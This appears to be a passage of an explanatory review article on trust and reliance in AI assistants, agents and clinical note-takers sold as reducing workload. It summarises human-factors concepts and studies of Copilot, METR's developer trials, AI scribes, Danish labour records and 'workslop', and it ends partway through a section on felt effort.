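# Reliance and trust in AI tools sold as reducing workload

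## What these tools promise and the terms used to study them

Companies sell many AI tools on the promise that they reduce workload, saving people time and effort by reading, drafting, taking notes or writing code. Whether they do depends partly on the tool and partly on which tasks people hand over and how closely they check the results. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked such questions about autopilots, alarms and factory control systems since the 1980s, and most of the terms in this subject come from their work.

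An office worker might have half an hour before a meeting to absorb a 60-page report. She opens it in an AI assistant, a tool built on a language model that answers, drafts or summarises on request, and asks for a one-page summary. Handing all or part of a task to a tool is called delegation. It is also a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the thinking a task needs. The summary arrives within seconds and reads well, but it describes the project's costs as falling, when in the report they fell at one site and rose at four others.

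She can discover this only by going back to the report, and the time and effort that takes is the cost of checking. Checking every line would mean more or less reading the report, but if she checks nothing, she goes into the meeting with a wrong figure.

### The products and who uses them

Microsoft's web pages are a fair example of how these tools are sold. Its office assistant, Copilot, works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other programs, where Microsoft promises that it will help users write, analyse data "and, most importantly, save time". Microsoft also suggests using it to summarise long documents. Elsewhere the company offers recaps of meetings and email threads, and better work "with less effort" while "Copilot does the heavy lifting". For hospitals, Microsoft (2026) sells Dragon Copilot, which records conversations in the clinic and helps staff write up their notes. Microsoft says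 it "reduces rework and cognitive burden". Some of these advertising claims are disputed, and they do not all promise the same thing.

Some newer products are AI agents, language-model systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input rather than only answering questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers build agents by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and adding software that lets it plan and work towards a goal. Microsoft says its office agent, Copilot Cowork, sends emails, schedules meetings, creates documents and manages the calendar on the user's behalf.

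Many people use these tools, but use varies by industry and type of job. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems in early 2026. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI in their jobs daily in August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and was between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), which reports a survey run with the polling company Ipsos, found that 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers used AI at work monthly. The most common uses are writing and editing, or research, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

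Programmers are among the heaviest users. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 73% of respondents who used coding assistants or agents used them every day. The most common were Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. About a third of daily AI users spent at least four hours a day with AI tools. Unlike Gallup's random sample, these respondents were volunteers, so the survey represents keen programmers better than programmers in general.

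### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds one, then repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Bengio and colleagues describe two stages of training that give it this ability. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which gradually picks up patterns in the material and the relations between them. In post-training, they refine the model for particular purposes, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or outputs that a computer can verify as correct, as in mathematics or programming.

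Neither pre-training nor a reward for what people prefer guarantees truth. Pre-training can lead a model to write that costs fell, whether or not they did, because such sentences are common in summaries. A person who rates two summaries without reading the report may well pick the one that reads better. Rewarding answers that a computer can check does bear on correctness, but a computer can check arithmetic much more easily than a summary.

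Bengio and colleagues give an example adapted from real output. A riddle describes something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The answer is a coffee bean. One model answered "sugar cube" and gave an explanation for each line, including that the cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee, and that it sits in a high cupboard until somebody crushes it. A second model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, went through a pencil and a candle before giving the coffee bean as its answer. The wrong answer is argued nearly as well as the right one, so a reader who did not know the solution would find little in the text to suggest a mistake.

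False statements of this sort are usually called hallucinations. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed them among the limits of current systems, along with "jagged" ability, meaning that a system does well on hard tasks and fails at some easier ones. An office worker who got a good summary last week therefore has weak evidence that today's is good, particularly if last week's document was of another kind.

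### Workload, trust and reliance

Workload is the demand a job places on a person. Researchers measure it as time taken, mental effort felt, or amount of work done. For felt effort, they often use the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. One measure can fall while another rises. The office worker may prepare for a meeting in ten minutes instead of two hours, yet find the meeting more of a strain because she has to defend figures she has not read in context. Her manager may also notice the spare time and send her two more reports. A claim that a tool saves time therefore needs different evidence from a claim that it lightens "cognitive burden".

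Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work draws on heavily, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a tool or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using the tool's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See link the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

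Some earlier writers instead defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object that such definitions obscure other influences on behaviour, such as workload and people's confidence in their own ability. If trust meant using the tool, researchers could not separate it from other reasons for using the tool.

People also use tools for reasons other than trust. With half an hour until the meeting, the office worker may have caught the assistant in several errors and still take its summary in, because the alternative is to arrive with nothing. People can also trust a tool and not use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

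Surveys of programmers show the same gap on a larger scale. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported rising use and falling trust in the same year. The share of developers who used AI tools or planned to went from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Those are figures for a whole population, so the new users and the new doubters could in principle be different people. The 2026 survey gets closer to individuals. In the results that Stack Overflow (2026) published, 12% of respondents did not trust AI output for most work tasks. People who did not use AI tools had a separate answer to choose, which they shared with the unsure, and fewer than 1% chose it. Most of that 12%, then, were presumably using tools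 they distrusted. (Stack Overflow also reports a leap in trust since 2025, but the answers on offer had changed, and the two years do not compare well.)

The most common answer in 2026, at 48%, was that respondents trusted the output when they could easily verify it. Trust therefore depends partly on how much effort checking takes. But people who can check the output don't always do so. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited at a London university use the Copilot built into a web browser to look up information and plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to open them. The sample was small and young, and the tasks carried little risk, so the finding may not hold for people with more at stake.

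A person's trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. Reliance is appropriate when the person relies on the tool where that gives the better result and on herself where it does not. The office worker could have well-calibrated trust, knowing that the assistant is unreliable with figures, and still rely on it inappropriately for them because she is late.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

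In 1997, the psychologist Parasuraman and the Honeywell researcher Riley sorted people's dealings with automation under four terms that the field still uses. One of them, "use", means that the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. This definition suits an autopilot, but it fits less well with a development that Seymour and colleagues point to, in which a company builds an assistant into the word processor and makes it the easiest way to begin a document.

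Misuse means over-reliance, or following the tool when one should not. It implies no bad intent, whereas in most writing on AI safety "misuse" refers to crime or attack. Parasuraman and Riley connect it with failures of monitoring and with biased decisions, which roughly correspond to what later research calls complacency and automation bias. Complacency is monitoring an automated process less than the situation requires. Automation bias is using a tool's output in place of one's own search and judgement, and so following its errors or missing what it fails to detect. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

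Disuse is under-reliance: people neglect or reject automation that would have helped them. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. Suppose an assistant screens contracts for a clause that one in a hundred lacks. It flags 95% of the contracts that lack it and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 contracts, it correctly flags nine or ten of the 10 faulty ones and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 sound ones. Roughly five flags in six are wrong, although the tool looks 95% accurate. A lawyer who starts to ignore the flags is reacting sensibly, but will then miss the real faults. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

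Abuse is the responsibility of designers and managers, not users. It occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for the people who work with it, whose jobs become whatever tasks the automation leaves over. For example, a firm might buy an assistant and then halve the time allowed for reading reports, leaving staff too little time to catch errors in the summaries. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an employee may fail to check a summary because of a decision made by senior managers.

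### How much the tool takes over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) stress in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, someone who used to read a report may now check a summary, which exercises different abilities. Over a long period, this change may lead to skill loss, a decline in what a person can do without the tool. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four functions to help designers decide what to automate and how far. The table applies these functions to the meeting, first with an assistant that summarises the report and then with an agent told to prepare the whole meeting.

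| Function | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The worker supplies the report | The agent finds the report, old minutes and related emails |
| Analysing it | The assistant selects and condenses the main points | The agent does so across all the documents |
| Recommending or deciding | The worker decides, unless she asks for a suggestion | The agent chooses the agenda and whom to invite |
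| Acting | The worker acts | The agent sends the invitations and circulates the summary |

Each function can also be automated to a greater or lesser degree. Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-point scale for decisions and actions, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts with no human involvement. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, such as a reply to an email. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, as when an agent waits for approval before sending the reply. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, as when the user lets the agent send the reply and report back.

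One product can therefore fit several categories. A clinical note-taker gathers information when it records a consultation and analyses it when it drafts the note. On Microsoft's page, an executive of the hospital group Sentara Health expects to combine Dragon's recordings with other software so that clinicians can identify relevant diagnoses in real time. That would bring the tool close to recommending diagnoses.

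Programmers seem to use AI less for the last function. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey found that 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% to find faults, but only 20% to deploy, operate or repair systems already in service. Caution is a plausible reason, though the survey does not establish it. A person can correct an error in a draft before it has any effect, but an agent that acts before anyone reviews its work may already have sent the wrong cost figure to everyone at a meeting.

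## Does the workload fall?

A tool that "reduces workload" might shorten each task, make the work feel easier, or leave people with less work in total. Advertisements rarely specify which. In 2025 a US advertising watchdog objected when Microsoft used evidence of users' impressions to support what looked like a claim about measured results.

### Microsoft's claims for Copilot

The US advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division in 1971 as a watchdog to check advertisements for truth and accuracy. In a decision of 30 May 2025, the watchdog reviewed claims on Microsoft's website about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of the assistant (National Advertising Division, 2025). Six of the claims concerned productivity or money.

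| Claim | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster" | Time per task | Microsoft withdrew it |
| "Writing a first draft 43% faster" | Time per task | Microsoft withdrew it |
| "Daily Time Saved: 420 hours" | Time in total | Microsoft withdrew it |
| 71% of users say Copilot saves them time on mundane tasks | Users' impression of time | Microsoft withdrew it |
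| A projected return of 112% to 457% over three years | Money | Microsoft withdrew it |
| Share of users who "say they are more productive": 67% after 6 weeks, 70% after 10, 75% after longer use | Users' impression of output | The division advised Microsoft to drop it or disclose its basis |

Microsoft told the division that it had removed the first five claims in the ordinary course of business and would not bring them back. The division therefore did not judge those claims on their merits and did not decide whether Copilot users finish everyday tasks 29% faster.

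The division did examine the sixth. Microsoft supported it with a survey of 885 business users, who rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements about Copilot's benefits. The advertised percentages matched the results. The division objected that exact percentages and periods suggest a measured gain, when the respondents had reported only an impression, and it did not think the word "say" was enough to correct this. It added that people know Copilot is meant to raise productivity, which may bias their answers. Microsoft replied that users won't use the tool or gain from it unless they perceive a benefit. That may well explain why people adopt a tool, but it doesn't show how much time they save.

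The rise from 67% to 75% may also reflect who kept using Copilot. The survey grouped users by how long they had used it, and people who found it useless may have given up before the tenth week. The share of satisfied users would then rise even if nobody became more productive.

The division was more favourable to Microsoft's claims about what Copilot can do. It accepted that Copilot can summarise documents and draft new text, but found that words such as "seamlessly" made Business Chat, a version of Copilot whose answers users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint by hand, sound better than it was. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but promised to follow the recommendations, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). The division is a self-regulatory body and depends on such cooperation. Government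 regulators can go further, as they did in a January 2025 order against the company DoNotPay, which the decision cites.

### Time spent on email, meetings and documents

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that avoids most of the problems with Microsoft's survey. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave Copilot to a random half of its volunteers for six months. The researchers, three of whom worked for Microsoft, used activity logs from Outlook, Teams and Word instead of asking people how much time they had saved.

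Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Having a licence cut that by 1.3 hours, an average that includes people who hardly used Copilot. For those who used it in at least half the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a cut of 3.6 hours, or 31%. This estimate assumes that the whole difference between the licensed and unlicensed halves of the sample came from the workers whom the licence turned into regular users, roughly 36 in every 100. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.3-hour figure does not depend on that assumption, so it is the better guide to what a firm gets from buying licences for a similar group.

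Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did not save time by ignoring people. They spent about 18 minutes less a week on email outside working hours. The researchers also report a gain in "concentration time", but they define this as stretches of at least half an hour in the working day without email activity, and people may not have been concentrating during them.

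Average time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same trial, reports that workers at six firms spent 26 minutes more a week in meetings, while workers at the firms with significant decreases spent 25 minutes less. The evidence on documents is more limited. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, saving about three days on a document that usually took twelve. But this is the time from creating a document to completing it, including nights and days when nobody opened it. Total time in Word did not fall, and single-author documents took as long as before.

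Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers could change their email habits on their own but needed colleagues to agree to shorter meetings. Half the workers with Copilot had at most one close colleague who also had it. Staff use of the tool ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another.

The logs do not record what anyone wrote. A worker who replies quickly with a wrong figure counts as saving time, and if a colleague has to correct the figure, the trial does not link that extra work to Copilot. The results are therefore better evidence about time spent on email, at least with the Copilot of 2023 and 2024, than about the amount of work in a firm.

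### Programmers who thought they were faster

Research on programmers gives the clearest example of people misjudging how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems. Each of the 16 experienced developers listed real jobs, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, that needed doing on a project they already worked on. The researchers then randomly chose which of the 246 jobs could be done with AI. For those jobs, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. For the rest, they could not use generative AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

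The researchers defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that a negative number means AI saved time. The developers expected S to be −24%. After the trial they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%. In other words, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, while the developers thought it had taken 80. Economists and machine-learning experts whom the researchers consulted were further out, with forecasts of −39% and −38%.

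These developers' forecasts for individual jobs followed the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 both with and without AI. They could tell long jobs from short ones but misjudged how AI would change the time a job took.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see where the time went. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they accepted. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may seem quicker, which could partly explain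 why developers misjudged their speed, but the researchers found no clear evidence that developers had traded speed for ease.

The result has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% slower, and the developers were an unusual group. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. An AI assistant new to such a project lacks much of the developers' unwritten knowledge. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

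METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less. The margin of error runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both ranges include zero.

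METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out the tasks on which AI saves the most time would make the trial underestimate the saving, and METR thinks it probably did. Agents also made time harder to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

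The second trial therefore gives some reason to think the slowdown of early 2025 has ended, but little indication of how much time AI tools now save. Refusing to work without a tool is evidence that people value it, but people in the first trial also valued a tool that was slowing them down.

### Effort: the case of clinical notes

Clinical note-takers provide the best evidence that an AI tool can make work feel lighter. They spare doctors typing that they often do in the evening. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. One group used DAX Copilot, a forerunner of Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, another used Nabla, and a third worked as usual. The researchers measured effort with the Physician Task Load scale, which is related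 to the NASA-TLX and runs from 0 to 400. Compared with usual care, scores fell by about 40 points with DAX Copilot and 32 with Nabla. Physicians with a note-taker also reported less exhaustion.

The physicians knew whether they had a note-taker, so their hopes for the product may have influenced their ratings. This is a smaller problem than it was for Microsoft's survey, because the trial had a comparison group and because the claim is about how demanding work feels, for which people's own reports are the natural evidence.

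When the reviewers combined studies of time spent on documentation, they found an average saving of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. The margin of error ran from a large saving to a moderate increase in time, and they rate the evidence as low certainty. They also warn that a few commercial products dominate the research, and that the effect on burnout could vary enough between settings to disappear in some.

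Other studies report larger gains but have weaker designs. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians in six US health systems answered questions before using an AI note-taker and again after 30 days. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and clinicians reported less mental demand and less time documenting after hours. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the tool's effect from clinicians' appreciation that their employer was doing something about paperwork. Thirty days is also too short to show whether the improvement lasts, or whether managers respond by booking more patients.

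A large saving on one task can shrink when that task is part of a longer job. In the primary care simulation reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a consultation when clinicians wrote notes by hand and 11.2% when they used AI, which gives the headline reduction of 69.1%. But clinicians also had to review and edit the drafts, and consultations overall were not significantly shorter.

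*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* summarizes earlier work suggesting that doctors who use note-takers for most of their notes save the most time. Practice may explain this, or the doctors with the most to gain may be the ones who keep using the tool. The benefit does not extend to clinical AI in general. The systematic review mentions one study in which workload rose with software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, and another in which it rose with sepsis alerts. Unlike a note-taker, which does a job the doctor already had to do, an alert gives the doctor something new to deal with.

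### What happens to the time saved

In Denmark, people who save time on tasks by using chatbots have not worked fewer hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. Unusually, the researchers could link the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. The average time saving was 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week.

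The researchers compared the hours and pay of people who adopted chatbots with those of similar people who did not, before and after the tools arrived. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an updated version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) estimated that the average effect was close to zero two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and they could rule out any change larger than 2%. They found the same among daily users and among people who reported large gains.

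Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks in their job. AI had created some of those tasks, such as reviewing its output or writing rules for its use. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on such tasks, compared with about 8% at workplaces that did not. Steady hours show that, up to the end of 2024, saving time on tasks had not given these workers a shorter week. They are not evidence that the tools failed to save time, because employees on fixed hours do not usually go home when they finish early.

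Official records are a limited measure of workload because they do not show when someone packs more into each hour or answers messages unpaid in the evening. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the Haas School of Business in Berkeley, noticed both changes at a US technology company with about 200 employees. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes their eight months of research there, from April to December 2025. They observed the office in person two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 long interviews with engineers, designers, researchers and others. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

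Employees took on more kinds of work. Product managers and designers began to write code, and people attempted jobs they would once have put off or passed to someone else. They also worked during breaks, typing a request over lunch or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could continue while they were away. They kept more tasks going at once, for example by running several agents in parallel, so they had to check the work often and constantly switch attention. As colleagues came to see this pace as normal, they expected faster work. Several people told the researchers that they felt more productive but no less busy.

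Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, recognised his own experience in the description. Willison (2026) says he gets a lot done working on two or three projects in parallel, but that "after just an hour or two" his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

The title of Ranganathan and Ye's article makes a broader claim than a study of one company can support. They had no comparison group, so they cannot tell how much busier the staff would have become without AI. A technology company that buys AI tools for its employees is also likely to employ people who are enthusiastic about them. The article presents research still in progress and gives no figures for hours or tasks before and after the staff began using AI. The Danish records show no sign that chatbots lengthened the working day, although they end before agents became common and would miss unpaid work.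 Ranganathan and Ye do explain convincingly how saved time can turn into more work without an order from a manager.

Ye told Counts, a writer at the business school, that people spoke of momentum when they described moments when they were using AI. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some of the same people described being stretched and less able to switch off. This may help explain why people's reports about AI conflict, since people could report relief when surveyed about their last task and strain when surveyed about the last month.

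### Work passed on to colleagues

At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, designers and managers saved time by writing code with AI, but engineers then had to review it, correct it and often finish it. This extra work frequently came through informal requests and went unrecorded.

Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab call the worst cases "workslop", which they define as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to advance the task (quoted in MacLellan, 2025). In an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, 40% said they had received some in the past month, according to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*. Each case took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each employee affected, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. BetterUp's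 *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 53% of employees admitted to sending it at least some of the time.

A researcher on the project told AB magazine, a publication for accountants, that dealing with workslop takes only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. Colleagues would therefore have spent most of the two hours dealing with poor work anyway. If the $186 covers the full two hours, as it appears to, the part due to AI is nearer $32. The figures also depend on recipients' memories and on their guesses about which documents came from an AI, and BetterUp sells services to employers who worry about such problems.

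There is nevertheless good evidence that some work moves to colleagues. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described receiving unchecked AI work and having to verify its claims or find the point in too much text. One complained of polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". Another objected to a label asking the recipient to verify AI-generated content, and thought a sender with no time to proofread had no right to expect the reader to do it. With such a label, the recipient at least knows that the work needs checking, but still has to check it. If the office worker forwards her one-page summary to six people with a warning attached, and all of them open the report to confirm the costs, her department has spent more time than if she had read the report herself.

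The same thing happens in open-source software, where volunteers review changes that strangers propose. Writing a plausible change or fault report with AI takes the sender little effort, but judging it takes an expert's time. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) calls this an externality, the economists' term for a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Its main evidence is 1,154 posts from online discussions in which developers had used the phrase "AI slop", so it explains the complaint better than it shows how common the problem is. It also cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl. He said that by October 2026, security reports about faults that an AI had invented had largely disappeared. Accurate reports written with AI still arrived in large numbers, and somebody had to read them, so more reliable tools can also create work for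 other people.

Larger data sets from software companies show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites activity logs that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, faults per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than output. The logs cannot prove that AI was the cause, since the teams may have changed in other ways, but they suggest that a firm which counts only each developer's output will overestimate what it has saved.

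### The case that the tools do save work

Many of the discouraging results are old for this field. The Copilot trial ended in October 2024, the Danish records end in December 2024, and the slowdown among programmers dates from early 2025, before most developers used agents. A defender of the tools could reasonably say that the evidence describes outdated products.

Newer reports are much more favourable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. METR had expected such a gap. For example, a researcher may spend an hour using AI to build an interactive display of her data that would have taken a week by hand. She seems to have saved a week, but she would never have built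 the display without AI, and it may hardly improve her project.

METR warns that such answers may be too high, as its own 2025 trial suggests. Developers in that trial thought a job took 80 minutes when it took 119, an error by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the survey were wrong by the same factor, their threefold gain in speed would really be twofold, and the lowest estimate of added value would fall to nothing. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size. METR's staff, who know the trial well, gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be keener on AI than most.

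Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day to its products in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents have at least doubled what each of Anthropic's researchers achieves, even though coding is only part of their job. Some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, but in the 2025 trial developers wrote 47% more lines for a given amount of planned work when they could use AI, and took longer over it. Extra lines on that scale would explain only a small part of an eightfold rise, so a substantial gain in output seems likely. But Anthropic's researchers may be achieving twice as much while working as hard as before.

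Some people are likely to save much more work than others. Among office workers, the best evidence of savings is for those who spend many hours on email and use an assistant most weeks. Among doctors, it is for those in outpatient clinics who write a note after every visit, though the evidence that they save effort is clearer than the evidence that they save time. Programmers probably save most on new projects or in code they do not know well. Employers matter too. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day, although these employers may also have more work that suits the tools.

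Email and clinical notes do well partly because they are frequent, one person can deal with them alone, and that person often knows enough to spot an error at once. A doctor can compare a draft note with what she remembers of the consultation. An office worker who receives a summary of a 60-page report she hasn't read has nothing to compare it with until she reads the report.

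## When handing over a task saves work

People hand mental work to a tool when they expect the help to be worth the effort of getting it. For example, people usually write a shopping list for twelve items but not for two. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) explain this behaviour with a metacognitive framework, one concerned with people's judgements of their own thinking.

People decide whether to hand over a task by comparing how much effort they expect it to take alone and with help. They can misjudge either one, so they can delegate badly even when the tool works well. For example, a person who doubts her memory is more likely to set a reminder, even if her memory is good.

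For an AI assistant, the time at stake is

time saved = time alone − (prompting + waiting + reading + checking + repairing)

Prompting means writing the request, and repairing means correcting the output, asking again or doing the task over. Only faulty output needs repair, so the average repair time per output is the time a repair takes multiplied by the share of outputs that are faulty.

Handing over a task appears to save more time when nobody checks the result. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who ask a model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, sends it off and finishes in six. The second analyst appears to have saved 28 minutes more, but whoever finds the errors will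 have to spend that time later. Lijo therefore proposes that researchers report the time saved together with the change in the share of finished work that contains an error.

### The speedup illusion on short tasks

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared what people expect from an AI assistant with what they get. Its three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and had 2,691 participants, drawn from an online panel to resemble the US adult population. The 24 tasks came in easier and harder versions, such as adding two numbers or seven, naming one Olympic medallist or five, and summarising a passage of 50 words or 200. People could do any of them alone in under five minutes.

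The second study measured time and effort. First, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and, on a seven-point version of the NASA-TLX, how demanding they would feel. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot, which they had to prompt at least once.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
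| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Felt effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Felt effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues call the gap in time a speedup illusion and the gap in effort an offloading illusion. People predicted fairly accurately how long the tasks would take them alone, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they had expected. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds is small enough to be due to chance. People also correctly predicted how easy the work would feel with the chatbot, but overestimated how hard it would feel without it.

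On the easier tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI than without it (70.2 seconds against 60.2). Results varied widely by task. AI saved about 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on tidying up a long, clumsy text, but added 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make.

Users spent an average of 48.7 seconds on prompting and 37.6 seconds on reading and using the answer. Together these account for practically all of the 86 seconds, so the chatbot's own speed hardly mattered. The prompting time apparently includes reading the task, which people working alone also had to do. Even so, typing a question about white and black paint takes longer than writing "grey". For 41% of prompts, participants copied the instructions word for word. Copying cut the average time with AI from 102 seconds to 66.

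Participants expected human help to save less time than AI help. The researchers asked some of those making predictions to imagine help from another participant, described as highly intelligent, and this group expected it to save about 11 seconds. Nobody did the tasks with a human helper, so it is unknown whether that forecast was more accurate.

People also used the chatbot more often than others had said they would. In the first study, 498 participants did four tasks each, with an optional chatbot below the answer box. They used it for 47% of tasks, whereas the people making predictions had chosen AI for 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. More than a fifth of participants used the chatbot to work out which day comes two days after Monday, although almost nobody had said they would.

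Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their own use of AI. The evidence is weaker than the evidence on time, because the researchers compared different people and asked how they would *prefer* to do each task. Someone can prefer to add 27 and 56 in her head and still use a chatbot that is right under the answer box. "I used AI because it was there," one participant in the third study said. The researchers also counted any prompt as use, including prompts from people who were curious or wanted to confirm an answer they already had.

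### Why felt effort fell in one study and not in the others

In the second study, AI clearly made the tasks feel easier. In the first, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 versus 1.99), and the third study had a similar result. The most likely explanation is that participants in the first and third studies chose whether to use AI.

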